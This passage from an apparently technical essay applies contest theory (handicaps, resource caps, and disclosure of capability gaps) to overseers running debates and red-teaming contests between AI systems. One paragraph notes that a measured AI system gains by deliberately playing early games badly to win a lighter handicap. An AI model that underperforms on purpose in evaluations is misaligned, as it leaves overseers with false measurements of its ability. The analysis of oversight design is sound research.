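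Favouring one of two identical contestants can also raise total effort. In *Biased Contests for Symmetric Players*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2016) model contests in which each score is effort plus a random error, and the organiser multiplies one side's effort by 1 + β and the other's by 1 − β. In their example, the cost of an extra unit of effort rises as effort grows, but ever more slowly. In a version where the difference between the two errors is spread evenly from −1 to 1, each side's effort is 0.25 when β = 0. When β = 0.5, the favoured side's effort is 0.5625 and the other's is 0.0625, so the total rises from 0.50 to 0.625, even though the favoured side wins 91% of the time. The bias raises one side's return on effort as much as it lowers the other's, but with costs of this shape the favoured side increases its effort by more than the other side reduces its own. If the cost of extra effort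 rose faster and faster, the bias would lower the total instead. Drugov and Ryvkin also give cases in which a bias makes the abler contestant more likely to win.

Theoretical support for the discouragement effect is weaker than its place in the literature suggests. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, review the standard models and find essentially only one, the lottery contest and its equivalents, in which a gap makes both sides reduce their effort, as is usually claimed. In the others, a gap may raise total effort, or may raise or lower it depending on how the researcher widens the gap. Near an even match, one side usually increases its effort and the other reduces it. The contest-design argument therefore depends on its success function more than is clear from its four premises.

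The effect of a capability gap also depends on how the gap arises. If an overseer takes two equal systems and makes one of them four times as strong, total effort falls from 0.50 to 0.32, but the work produced, s·e1 + e2, rises from 0.50 to 0.80. She may therefore accept the lower effort.

All of this assumes that both sides know the gap. *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023) shows that offsetting the gap still maximizes total effort when the value of the prize is the unknown, provided that both sides learn the same about it. "Choosing the handicap and the disclosure together" covers the harder case of a hidden gap.

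### Experiments with people

Experiments on people partly support the theory. *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action* (Schotter and Weigelt, 1992) reports laboratory tournaments in which some participants faced higher costs of effort than others. All participants exerted more effort under rules that treated everybody alike than under rules that discriminated against the disadvantaged group. Rules that went further and favoured that group raised effort when its cost disadvantage was severe and lowered it when the disadvantage was mild. The formula above shows the same pattern, because a fixed favour that roughly cancels a large gap will overcorrect a small one.

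In *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*, Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2009) tested handicaps and head starts on a task that required real work. They paired children from two similar schools, one of which had given its pupils more training in the task. Some pairs competed without any adjustment, and others competed after the experimenters pointed out the difference in experience. In the remaining groups, the less experienced children received either a lump-sum bonus, which is a head start, or a proportional bonus, which is in effect a handicap on their rivals. The experimenters set both bonuses to give the two schools an equal chance. The bonuses did not lower performance, which counts against the common worry that favoured contestants slack off, though the result falls short of the gain that the lottery formula predicts.

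Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly looked at what happens to athletes when a star enters the competition. Drugov and Ryvkin reviewed this work in 2020 and found mixed results. Brown's 2011 study of golf found that the other players did worse, and a later study found the same in chess. Studies of sprinting, other track and field events and swimming found that the other competitors did better. These studies measure performance, which nerves and pacing also affect, so even the negative results don't show that anyone chose to try less. The sports also differ in how well competitors can see and follow each other during the event, and that could matter more than the size of the gap.

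### Score adjustments and resource limits

An overseer can even up a contest between AI systems by changing how the judge counts each side's work or what each side can do. Economists mostly study the first method, while developers often use the second because a token limit or a smaller model is easy to arrange.

A score adjustment is simple if the judge reports a probability or a share of votes. In a lottery contest, system 1's odds of winning are αs·e1/e2, so multiplying the odds by α applies the handicap exactly. A vote of 6–2 gives system 1 a share of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. With α = 1/4, the odds become 0.75 to 1 and the share becomes 0.43. The overseer can base rewards on the adjusted share and still take the verdict from the original votes, so the handicap needn't alter which answer she believes. She can't adjust effort directly. Yu points out that organisers usually see only noisy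 signs of performance, so treating a bias as a direct adjustment to effort needs care.

Under the lottery formula with s = 4, resource limits affect the contest differently. The table compares the handicap with capping the stronger system's effort, replacing that system with one no better than its rival, and giving the small head start described earlier. "Work produced" is 4·e1 + e2, except in the last row, where both systems are equally productive.

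| Rule | Stronger side's effort | Weaker side's effort | Total effort | Work produced | Stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Head start of 0.1 for the weaker side | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 80% |
| Handicap α = 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 50% |
| Cap of 0.0625 on the stronger side | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Weaker model in place of the stronger | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

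The cap evens the odds and gets the weaker system to try harder, but it reduces the stronger system's effort by more. Total effort falls slightly, and the work produced falls by more than a third. Swapping in a weaker model draws as much effort as the handicap but produces 40% as much work. An overseer who wants to find subtle flaws in a solution, or attacks that nobody has thought of, would be giving up ability she needs to get an even contest. The word limit in the Google DeepMind debates had this drawback.

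Where possible, loosening the limits on the weaker side avoids the problem. An attacker with more trial queries, or a debater with more room to reason, gets stronger without weakening the other side. The overseer has to supply the extra computation, and the extra resources may not close a gap in skill.

Resource limits have one large advantage over score adjustments. A 500-token cap constrains any system that would have used more, whether or not it responds to incentives. If premise 2 fails, changing what the systems can do may be the only way to change what they produce, at least within a single contest. If the contest also trains the systems, what each one learns depends partly on how strong its opponent is.

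### Noisy judges and exact checkers

The two kinds of contest need different rules, so the overseer has to know which one she is running. Fu and Wu give two derivations of the lottery contest that help here.

In one of them, a judge ranks the contestants by the logarithm of each side's score plus a random error. The errors are independent and drawn from a particular, roughly bell-shaped distribution with a longer upper tail. Each side's chance of coming first is then exactly its share of the total score. Doubling the spread of the errors is the same as raising each score to the power r = 1/2. For s = 4, this lowers the stronger system's win rate without a handicap from 80% to 67%, and total effort from 0.32 to 0.22.

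A noisier judge thus closes part of the gap, so multiplying the odds by 1/2 is enough to even the contest. The overseer doesn't need to work out r to find this number, because head-to-head win rates before the same judge already include the effect of the noise. She only has to cancel the odds she observes.

A person or a language model judging a debate fits this description fairly well, and for such a judge a multiplier is a better tool than a head start. The description doesn't fit a judge with leanings of its own, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had, because a leaning gives one side a handicap that the overseer didn't choose.

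When the winner is picked by an exact checker, such as a program that runs tests on code or verifies a formal proof, the all-pay auction is the right model only if a system's effort reliably determines its score. If it doesn't, the result can be a lottery contest even with no error in the judging, as Fu and Wu's other derivation shows. Suppose each unit of effort produces one random attempt, each side submits its best attempt, and the checker picks the better of the two. If the sides make n1 and n2 attempts of equal average quality, every attempt is equally likely to be the best, so side 1 wins with probability n1/(n1 + n2).

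Language models usually produce different answers on different attempts, and developers often generate many and keep the best. The lottery contest is therefore a reasonable starting assumption even with an exact checker, and the all-pay auction is the limiting case for systems whose results hardly vary. The overseer can test which model fits better by running the same pair repeatedly at fixed budgets. If the side with the higher budget wins almost every time, the contest is close to an all-pay auction, and a head start for the weaker side is worth trying.

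Some exact checks return only yes or no, such as whether an attack extracted the private data, so there is no score to multiply. The overseer can still change the resources or give the weaker side a larger reward for winning. Mealem and Nitzan treat the second approach as a tax on one contestant's prize and a subsidy to the other's. In their model, the best tax narrows the difference in what the prize is worth to each side, but in lottery contests it doesn't eliminate that difference.

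## Disclosing the gap

Unlike a handicap, which changes how much a system gains from effort, disclosure changes only what the system believes about its rival. It requires almost nothing from the overseer, who might, for example, add the rival's Elo rating to each debater's instructions or leave it out.

A disclosure policy has to settle three things:

- **What the overseer reveals.** She can reveal the gap, the rules that offset it, or the fact that the contest is a test. Revealing a rule can reveal the gap as well. A system that learns that α = 1/4, and knows that the overseer wants even odds, can work out that s = 4.
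- **Who learns it.** She can tell both systems, one of them, or the judge. A judge who hears that one debater is much stronger may discount its arguments, which imposes a handicap of unknown size.
- **How finely.** She can give an exact rating, a band such as "within 100 points", or a noisy signal that is sometimes wrong.

Economists have mostly studied what contestants learn about each other's strength. Their models usually leave out the judge, and the contestants never doubt that the prize is real.

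The overseer commits to the policy before she learns the gap. If she decided case by case, she would announce every even match, because an even match draws more effort when both systems know it is even. Both systems could then infer from her silence that they were badly matched. *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types* (Serena, 2021) shows that an organiser who decides after learning the gap gets the same effort as one who always discloses. An overseer who runs thousands of contests from one script can commit easily, though the systems must also know the policy.

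### Reading the answer off a curve

The standard method comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*. It works like this for a contest in which one side doesn't know how strong its rival is:

1. For each belief the uninformed side might hold, calculate the total effort that would follow, and plot effort against belief.
2. Treat a disclosure policy as a way of splitting the starting belief into several new ones. The new beliefs must average out to the starting one, because good news in some cases implies bad news in others.
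3. Average the effort over the new beliefs. With two new beliefs, this average lies on the straight line joining two points of the curve.

If the curve is concave, meaning it lies above every such line, any split lowers effort and the overseer should reveal nothing. If it is convex, it lies below the lines and she should reveal everything. If it is concave in some places and convex in others, a partial signal may be best.

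Take the lottery contest from earlier sections. System 1 knows its own skill s, which is either 1 or 4, and system 2 knows only the odds. System 1's best effort satisfies s·e1 + e2 = √(s·e2), which rearranges the condition in "Handicaps and head starts". System 2 has to average over the two cases. Solving both conditions gives

**e2 = (E[1/√s] / (1 + E[1/s]))², total effort = 2·e2,**

where E is the average under system 2's belief. Epstein and Mealem, in *Who Gains from Information Asymmetry?*, derive the same solution. If system 2 thinks the two cases equally likely, the averages are 0.75 and 0.625, so e2 is 0.213 and total effort is 0.426.

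| System 2's belief that s = 4 | Total effort if the overseer says nothing | Average total effort if she reveals s |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.466 | 0.455 |
| 50% | 0.426 | 0.410 |
| 75% | 0.378 | 0.365 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.320 |

The middle column gives the curve's values, and the right-hand column gives the values on the straight line between its ends. The curve is concave, so not disclosing the gap is better, by about 4% at even odds.

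Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has a curve of mixed shape. A prosecutor wants convictions, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. With no evidence the judge convicts nobody, and with perfect evidence she convicts 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. It implicates 60% of defendants, half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. She knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, but it is still reasonable for her to convict the people it implicates. The method requires the prosecutor to report the result truthfully, whatever it is.

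### One side's strength is hidden

Zhang and Zhou applied this method to lottery contests in *Information Disclosure in Contests* (2014). Everybody knows how much contestant A values the prize, but only contestant B knows B's value, which is either low or high. The organiser wants to maximise total effort. Zhang and Zhou prove that she should reveal B's value if A's value is at least √(low × high), and otherwise reveal nothing. Her best choice doesn't depend on how likely each value is, and with only two possible values a partial signal never does better.

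Suppose B's value is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so the threshold is 2. Their formula gives these totals:

| A's value | Total effort if A learns B's value | Total effort if A does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

The effect of silence on average total effort depends mostly on the case where B's value is high, because most of the effort comes from that case. When A's value is 1, silence raises total effort from 0.80 to 0.92 against a high-value B, because A doesn't know how badly outmatched it is. Against a low-value B, silence lowers total effort only from 0.50 to 0.46. When A's value is 4, a high-value B is an even match, and hiding this from A lowers total effort from 2.00 to 1.71.

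With three or more possible values, a partial signal usually does best. If A's value is only a little too low for full disclosure to be best, the organiser should reveal every value except the two highest, and send the same message for those two. In one of Zhang and Zhou's examples, A's value is 2.5 and B's is 1, 4 or 9 with equal probability. Under the best rule, the organiser sends one message when B's value is 1 and another when it is 4. When it is 9, the organiser sends the first message 67% of the time and the second 33%. A therefore never learns for certain that B's value is 9. Total effort is 1.447 under this rule, against 1.432 for disclosing nothing and 1.403 for full disclosure.

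A contestant who places a high value on winning behaves like one with high skill, but Zhang and Zhou's "effort" then corresponds to what the previous section called work produced, s·e1 + e2. Whether to disclose the gap can depend on which of total effort and work produced the overseer wants to raise. Suppose system 1 is either 4 or 16 times as skilled as system 2, with equal odds. Revealing which it is raises total effort slightly, from 0.210 to 0.215, but lowers work produced from 0.97 to 0.87. An overseer who cares about the quality of the arguments or attacks should therefore not disclose the gap, while one who wants both systems to use as much computation as possible should. Clark and Kundu, and Deng and colleagues, also let the organiser set a handicap, which "Choosing the handicap and the disclosure together" covers.

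### The higher score always wins

In an all-pay auction where each contestant's value is private, disclosure lowers total effort. Morath and Münster (2008) showed this for the standard case. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2026), in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*, proved it for individuals who decide whether to enter before learning about their rivals.

The following example shows where the loss comes from. Each of two contestants values the prize at 1 or 4, with equal probability.

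| Values | Probability | Total effort if both learn the values | Total effort if neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| One of each | 50% | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| Both 4 | 25% | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Average | | 1.56 | 1.75 |

Disclosure makes contestants compete harder in even matches, but in uneven ones it causes the discouragement effect, in which the disadvantaged contestant reduces its effort. Without disclosure, a contestant that values winning highly has to allow for the possibility that its rival values winning just as much.

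The result changes when each side is a group. Boosey and colleagues study groups in which only the best member's effort counts, so members are tempted to leave the work to each other. Telling members about their teammates but not their rivals always raises total effort, because it settles who should do the work. Telling them about both groups may raise or lower it. An overseer who fields several attackers as a team could likewise tell them about their teammates but not their opponents.

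A noisy signal can raise total effort above its level without disclosure if both sides see it. Chen (2019), in *Information Disclosure in Contests* (not the Zhang and Zhou paper with the same main title), compares signals that an organiser sends privately to each contestant with signals she makes public. Each private signal indicates whether the rival's value is high or low and is correct with some fixed probability. Unless they are pure noise, private signals always lower total effort. A signal that the rival's value is high makes a high-value contestant try harder but discourages a low-value one.

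A public signal can instead convince both contestants that they are probably well matched. They then compete so hard that neither expects to gain anything, because their effort uses up the whole value of the prize. The organiser can't send this signal every time, because it must send a different one when the contestants are likely to be unevenly matched. Even so, Chen constructs a public signalling policy that draws more effort than disclosing nothing.

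Kuang, Zhao and Zheng (2018) find in *Information Design in Simultaneous All-Pay Auction Contests* that the best public message also depends on whether the two sides' strengths are correlated. AI systems' strengths could easily be correlated, since two models from the same developer probably share many strengths and weaknesses.

### Both sides' strengths are hidden

Serena studies lottery contests in which each side knows only its own strength. Always disclosing the contestants' strengths draws more effort than never disclosing them if strong contestants are more common than weak ones, and less if they are rarer. When the two types are equally common, both policies draw the same effort.

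The best rule of this kind doesn't depend on how common strong contestants are. The organiser should announce the contestants' strengths only when both are strong. Announcing them only when both are weak is the worst rule. For a prize worth 1, with each side equally likely to be weak or four times as productive, Serena's model gives the following amounts of work produced:

| When the overseer announces both strengths | Both strong | One of each | Both weak | Average |
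|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when both are strong | 2.00 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Always | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Never | 1.64 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| Only when both are weak | 1.48 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Under the best rule, a strong contestant that is told nothing knows that its rival is weak. A weak contestant never learns whether its rival is strong or weak, so it tries harder than it would against a rival it knew to be strong. The strong contestant knows this and has to work harder in response.

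Serena's advice reverses if the organiser wants to maximise the chance that a strong contestant wins. The organiser should then either always disclose or never disclose, and should disclose if strong contestants are rarer than weak ones. This matters for overseers who care more about the verdict than about effort.

Melo Ponce (2020), in *The Secret Behind The Tortoise and the Hare*, lets the organiser send different private messages to the two sides. In this model each contestant is weak or strong and either works or shirks. Ideally the organiser would tell evenly matched contestants everything and mismatched ones nothing, but contestants who were told nothing would then infer that they were mismatched. The best rule instead sends partial messages that differ between the two sides. Sometimes the weaker contestant learns exactly whom it faces, but the stronger one can't tell when this has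 happened.

Private messages work well in Melo Ponce's model, where the organiser can coordinate what the two sides hear, and badly in Chen's, where the organiser sends each side an independent message of the same accuracy. The contests also differ in that only Chen's contestants can choose any level of effort.

### How much disclosure matters

In all these examples, disclosing the gap instead of hiding it changes total effort or work by at most about 12%. In the lottery contest with s = 4, the fair handicap raises total effort by 56%. The handicap is therefore the main way to deal with a large gap. Disclosure is a smaller adjustment, and the overseer can easily get its direction wrong.

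Laboratory evidence on disclosing a rival's ability is harder to use than the theory. Chen cites studies by Sheremeta (2010) and by Fallucchi and colleagues (2013) as showing that contestants can spend more in total when they learn about a rival's past performance or spending. Contestants can infer something about a rival's strength from what it has done, but they may also copy the rival or want to outdo it, so a rise in effort doesn't confirm the curves above. An experiment that varied what people know about a rival's ability itself would need a large sample to detect the 4% difference in the first example, since people differ a good deal in how hard they compete. "Whether AI systems act on what they are told about a rival" covers how AI systems respond to such information.

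### Contestants who reveal their own strength

Keeping the capability gap secret works only if the contestants don't disclose it either. Epstein and Mealem study a contest in which one side knows its own ability and can announce it beforehand. If that side can only tell the truth or say nothing, the rival ends up fully informed, but if it can lie, its announcements aren't credible and its ability stays secret.

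The earlier example, in which system 1 is either s = 4 or s = 16 times as skilled as system 2, shows how this happens. If system 2 doesn't know which, system 1's average return after effort is 0.84 when s = 16 and 0.70 when s = 4. The stronger version gains by proving its strength, because system 2 then nearly gives up and system 1's return rises to 0.89. But once system 2 expects this, it takes silence to mean s = 4, and the weaker version's return falls to 0.64 whether or not it discloses its strength. The overseer, who chose silence to get 0.97 units of work, now gets 0.87.

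*Voluntary Disclosure in Asymmetric Contests*, by Ewerhart and Lareida, gives a much more general result. It considers contests with an element of luck in which both sides may have private information that they can prove. If one side is the favourite whatever that information turns out to be, the only equilibrium is full disclosure. The strongest type of favourite reveals itself to discourage the underdog, and the weakest type of underdog reveals itself in the hope that the favourite will ease off. The next most extreme types then have the same reason to reveal themselves, and so on. According to the University of Zurich's *Top Publication in Game Theory*, the result also holds when only one side has private information, and claims that nobody can check never affect the outcome.

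In an earlier version of this work, Ewerhart and Grünseis note that both sides may end up worse off than if neither had been able to reveal anything. They also contrast their finding with the opposite result in the all-pay auction.

A contestant who can commit to a noisy signal can do still better. *Strategically revealing capabilities in General Lotto games* (Paarporn and Brown, 2022) models two sides that divide their resources among several battlefields. One side's budget is either large or small, and its rival sees a signal about it before deciding how much to invest. The best signal always reports a large budget truthfully and sometimes reports a small one as large. This maximizes the chance that the rival stays out altogether, and in some cases it nearly doubles the signaller's payoff. An overseer who wants both sides to try hard would not want to let either of them control such a signal.

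How much each AI system learns about the gap depends on what it and its opponent can prove or observe. A debater can't prove its ability just by claiming it, but a strong opening argument is evidence of strength, and the overseer can't hide that argument from the opponent when the two take turns. GPT-Red can estimate the gap from the success rate of its trial queries, whatever the overseer tells it. A tighter cap on these queries would help hide the gap but would also weaken the attacker.

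## Choosing the handicap and the disclosure together

How a system responds to news about its rival depends on the handicap. Suppose an overseer has doubled the score of an unknown newcomer. If the opponent learns that the newcomer is strong, it has little reason to try, because it faces a strong rival whose score is also doubled. If the overseer had halved the newcomer's score instead, the same news would discourage the opponent much less. Clark and Kundu study how this affects an overseer who sets both the handicap and the disclosure policy.

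### A newcomer of unknown strength

In their model, the newcomer's relative skill s is either x or 1/x, where x is less than 1. With x = 1/4, the newcomer is either a quarter as strong as the incumbent or four times as strong. The newcomer knows which, but the incumbent and the overseer know only how likely each case is. Events run in this order:

1. The overseer sets α, the multiplier on the newcomer's score, and announces it.
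2. She announces a disclosure policy.
3. The newcomer's skill is settled, and the policy produces a message that both sides see.
4. The incumbent updates its belief, and both sides choose their effort at the same moment.

If the message reveals s, total effort is 2αs/(1 + αs)², as in "Handicaps and head starts", averaged over the two cases. If the message reveals nothing, the formula for a contest with one uninformed side still applies, with αs in place of s:

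**total effort = 2α · (E[1/√s] / (α + E[1/s]))²**

With x = 1/4 and even odds, E[1/√s] is 1.25 and E[1/s] is 2.125. The formula holds as long as the weak newcomer competes, which it always does when α is above 1 − x, or 0.75 here. The table gives total effort for four values of α.

| α | Weak newcomer, gap disclosed | Weak newcomer, gap hidden | Strong newcomer, gap disclosed | Strong newcomer, gap hidden | Average, disclosed | Average, hidden |
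|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.278 | 0.270 | 0.363 | 0.314 | 0.320 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.422 | 0.198 | 0.312 | 0.321 | 0.367 |
| 2.125 | 0.453 | 0.426 | 0.188 | 0.309 | 0.321 | 0.368 |

Disclosure makes no difference at α = 1 because the incumbent's optimal effort is 0.16 whether it faces a rival it will usually beat or one it will usually lose to. Extra effort gains it equally little against either.

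At α = 2, the weak newcomer is only two to one behind, while the strong one is eight to one ahead. An informed incumbent exerts effort of 0.222 against the weak newcomer and 0.099 against the strong one, while an uninformed incumbent exerts 0.184 against both. By hiding the gap, the overseer loses a little effort in the close contest but gains much more in the lopsided one.

At α = 0.8, hiding the gap lowers total effort against either newcomer. The uninformed incumbent exerts effort of 0.146, while an informed one would exert 0.139 against the weak newcomer and 0.181 against the strong one. The handicap gives the incumbent a realistic chance against the strong newcomer, but an uninformed incumbent can't take full advantage of it.

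### When the handicap is already fixed

Clark and Kundu give the best disclosure policy for every value of α. For x = 1/4, it changes as follows:

- **From about 0.18 up to 1**, which holds the newcomer back, the overseer should reveal the gap.
- **From 1 to 3.5**, which favours the newcomer, she should hide it.
- **From 3.5 to 11**, she should hide it if the newcomer is probably weak, and otherwise reveal some or all of it.
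- **Above 11**, she should reveal it.

The two upper limits are 3 + 2x and 3 + 2/x. When α is above 11, the newcomer is ahead even if it is weak, and an incumbent that expects an average newcomer has almost no reason to try. Revealing the gap at least gets some effort from the incumbent when the newcomer is weak. When α is below 0.18, the weak newcomer may give up, and the best policy is to reveal nothing or part of the truth, depending on the odds.

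When α = 6 and the newcomer is weak 20% of the time, the overseer can disclose partially by sending the message "possibly weak" whenever the newcomer is weak and also in 20% of the cases where it is strong. In all other cases she reports that it is strong. An incumbent that receives the "possibly weak" message estimates a 56% chance that the newcomer is weak. Partial disclosure raises total effort only slightly, to 0.160 from 0.157 under either full disclosure or silence.

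These results help an overseer who can't change the handicap, such as when it comes from a judge's own leanings. If the leaning moderately favours the side whose strength is unknown, she should say nothing about the gap, but if it works moderately against that side, she should reveal it.

The neutral point is α = 1 here only because the two skill levels, x and 1/x, are reciprocals. For any two skill levels x and y, Clark and Kundu put it at 1/√(xy). This explains two examples from "Disclosing the gap", both with α = 1. When s was 1 or 4, the neutral point was 0.5, so the newcomer was already mildly favoured and silence was better. When s was 4 or 16, the neutral point was 0.125, and the newcomer was so far ahead that disclosure was better, as it is above α = 11 here.

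Clark and Kundu find that in this setting, if the overseer uses head starts (fixed bonuses added to the scores) instead of a multiplier, disclosure never matters and every bonus lowers total effort. With x = 1/4 and even odds, each unit of bonus lowers total effort by one unit if it goes to the incumbent and by 2.125 units if it goes to the newcomer.

### Choosing both

Clark and Kundu prove that an overseer who can set both the handicap and the disclosure does best either to hide the gap and favour the newcomer or to reveal the gap and hold the newcomer back. She therefore never needs a partial signal. Which of the two is better depends on how likely the newcomer is to be weak.

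If she hides the gap, the best multiplier is α = E[1/s], the probability-weighted average of the fair handicaps against a weak newcomer (4) and a strong one (1/4). At even odds α is 2.125, and total effort is 0.368. If she reveals the gap, no single value of α raises total effort above about 0.321, because a multiplier that evens one contest makes the other more lopsided.

| Chance that the newcomer is weak | Best result if she reveals the gap | Best result if she hides it |
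|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.423, with α = 0.28 | 0.400, with α = 0.20 |
| 41% | 0.348, with α = 0.36 | 0.348, with α = 1.79 |
| 50% | 0.321, with α = 1.8 | 0.368, with α = 2.125 |
| 80% | 0.423, with α = 3.6 | 0.445, with α = 3.25 |

When the newcomer is weak only 20% of the time, the overseer should disclose the gap and set α near 0.28. This makes the contest against a strong newcomer almost even, and leaves a weak newcomer with little chance of winning. Hiding the gap is slightly worse, because the best handicap without disclosure is so severe that a weak newcomer doesn't compete.

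The best policy changes abruptly when the chance that the newcomer is weak is about 41%. On one side of that point, the overseer should cut the newcomer's score to about a third and disclose the gap. On the other, she should nearly double the score and disclose nothing. Both policies draw the same effort at the switch, so a slight error in her estimate loses little effort, but a larger one loses more. Suppose she assumes even odds, but the newcomer is weak only 30% of the time and the incumbent knows this. Her policy then draws an effort of 0.31, while the best policy would draw 0.39.

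The policy that draws the most effort can also be unfair. At even odds, with α = 2.125 and the gap hidden, a weak newcomer wins 41% of its contests and a strong one wins 85%. The newcomer therefore wins 63% overall, even though it is equally likely to be the weaker or the stronger side. This matters to an overseer who uses the verdict, but not to one who only wants effort.

### An overseer who can measure the gap

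In Clark and Kundu's model, the overseer must set the handicap α before she learns anything about the newcomer. They treat the handicap as a general rule, made without knowing who will compete, as in research contests or sport. They note that without uncertainty she would set α = 1/s. Applying this result to an overseer who can measure the gap is an inference from their model.

If she measures s before each contest and sets α = 1/s, total effort is 0.50 every time, 36% more than the best she can do at even odds without measuring. Her choice about disclosure has less than half that effect, since hiding the gap raises total effort by 15% at α = 2.125.

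Once she has done this, she has little left to disclose. The gap affects a system's chances only through αs, and αs is now always 1. A system that knows the contest is even would choose the same effort whether or not it also knew that s was 4. She still needs to tell both sides that she has offset the gap, and they need to believe her.

The overseer's estimate of s can be rough. If both sides know the gap, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 3, or about 190 Elo points, still leads to effort slightly above 0.368.

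Under full disclosure in Clark and Kundu's model, the overseer learns how strong the newcomer is from the same test as the incumbent. If she could still change α at that point, she would get 0.50 instead of 0.321. So choosing the handicap and the disclosure together matters mainly when she can't act on what she learns. She may have promised to use the same protocol for every model she evaluates, or one of the systems may change after every round of training, so that her last measurement is out of date.

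Measuring strength also gives the systems a reason to hide it. A newcomer with s = 4 has an average return after effort of 0.25 when α is 1/4 and 0.64 with no handicap. If it understands that early games will determine its handicap, it gains by playing them badly, provided enough games follow. Clark and Kundu's overseer avoids this problem because nothing the newcomer does can change α.

### When only the winner's work counts

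*Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests*, by Deng and colleagues, also gives the overseer both tools, in an all-pay auction. Each side's strength, measured by its cost per unit of effort, is public, but neither side knows at first whether the prize's value is high or low. The overseer runs a test that gives good or bad news about the value, and she commits in advance to sharing the result with both sides, only one or neither.

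To maximize total effort, she should offset the difference in costs and give both sides the same information, as "Handicaps and head starts" mentioned. Telling both sides works as well on average as telling neither, because each side's effort is proportional to what it thinks the prize is worth.

The answer can change if she uses only the winner's work. Let μ be the chance of good news, H the expected value of the prize after good news and L its expected value after bad news. Let c be the stronger side's cost of effort as a fraction of the weaker side's. Deng and colleagues show that asymmetric treatment is best when

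**μ·H > (2 + 2c)·L.**

The overseer should then tell only the weaker side, and multiply the stronger side's score by c/μ instead of the fair multiplier c. If the two sides are equal, c is 1 and the condition becomes μ·H > 4L. She can then tell either side, as long as she favours the other.

An earlier version of the work, *Information Favoritism and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023), gives formulas for both kinds of effort. If the two sides are equal, the prize is worth 1 or 10 with equal probability, and the test is perfectly accurate, then μ·H is 5 and 4L is 4, so the condition holds.

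| Rule | Total effort | Winner's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tell both or neither, with no multiplier | 5.50 | 3.67 |
| Tell neither, and double one side's score | 2.75 | 2.06 |
| Tell one side, with no multiplier | 3.25 | 2.54 |
| Tell one side, and double the other's score | 5.00 | 3.75 |

Using only the handicap or only the disclosure does a lot of damage, but using both does slightly better than using neither. With both, the informed side gives up when the news is bad, because the prize is worth little to it and the scoring is against it. The uninformed side doesn't know this and still spends 2.5 on average. When the news is good, the informed side values the prize enough to overcome the scoring and spends anything up to 10. If neither side knew the prize's value, neither would spend more than 5.5. The winner's effort averages 2.5 after bad news and 5 after good news, compared with 3.67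 in either case when neither side knows.

In this example, the winner's effort rises by 2% and total effort falls by 9%. The condition is easier to meet when the two sides are less equal. If the stronger side's costs are a quarter of the weaker side's, μ·H has to exceed only 2.5L. The weaker side is the one to inform because it will sometimes give up, and it would not have contributed much anyway.

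An overseer may also give the prize to one side and use the other side's work. Deng and colleagues mention Netflix, which ran a contest for a better recommendation algorithm and did not adopt the winner's. If she uses the better work whoever wins, unequal treatment helps more. In the example above, the best effort averages 3.96 under the last rule in the table and 3.67 under the first. When the sides differ in strength, the advice about whom to tell reverses. She should inform the stronger side and handicap it heavily, since she can use its work even when it loses.

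The overseer's aim also matters when contestants have to survive a first round. In *Disclosure and Favoritism in Sequential Elimination Contests*, Fu and Wu (2022) find that whether an organiser should tell the finalists how they ranked in that round depends on what the organiser wants to maximise.

For two AI systems, the value of the prize might correspond to how much a win will count in training. Deng and colleagues studied whether to reveal the prize's value, so their result doesn't settle whether to tell a system how strong its rival is.

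### What these models take for granted

The overseer has to keep her promises even when breaking them would benefit her. At α = 2.125, announcing that the newcomer is weak would raise total effort from 0.43 to 0.45, but silence works only if the incumbent trusts her not to make that announcement.

A strong newcomer can also undermine the policy by proving its strength. With the same α, this raises its return after effort from 0.73 to 0.80. Silence then reveals that a newcomer is weak, as in "Disclosing the gap", and total effort falls to 0.321. Clark and Kundu omit this possibility and refer readers to other work on contestants who can reveal their own strength.

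Both models assume that everyone starts from the same probabilities, knows the rules, and knows that the others know them too. An earlier paper, *Confidence Management in Tournaments* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2020), lets the uninformed side be wrong about how likely its rival is to be strong. It uses the lottery contest that Zhang and Zhou studied, in which a side's strength is how much it values the prize.

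In one of the earlier examples, A values the prize at 1 and B values it at 1 or 4 with equal probability. If A has the right odds, total effort is 0.69 when the overseer says nothing and 0.65 when she reveals B's value. If A underestimates its rival and puts the chance of a high value at only 10%, total effort under silence rises to 0.74, and correcting A's mistake would lower it. If A overestimates its rival and puts the chance at 90%, total effort under silence falls to 0.62, below the 0.65 under full disclosure. The advice to stay silent is wrong once A's estimate is above about 76%.

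For a favourite the effects are reversed, because a favourite that underestimates its rival slacks off. An overseer therefore has to know what the uninformed side believes as well as what is true. A language model's beliefs about its rival may be badly out of date, particularly if it was trained before the rival existed. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, find that a contestant with very low or very high confidence exerts less effort than its rival, while one with intermediate confidence exerts more.

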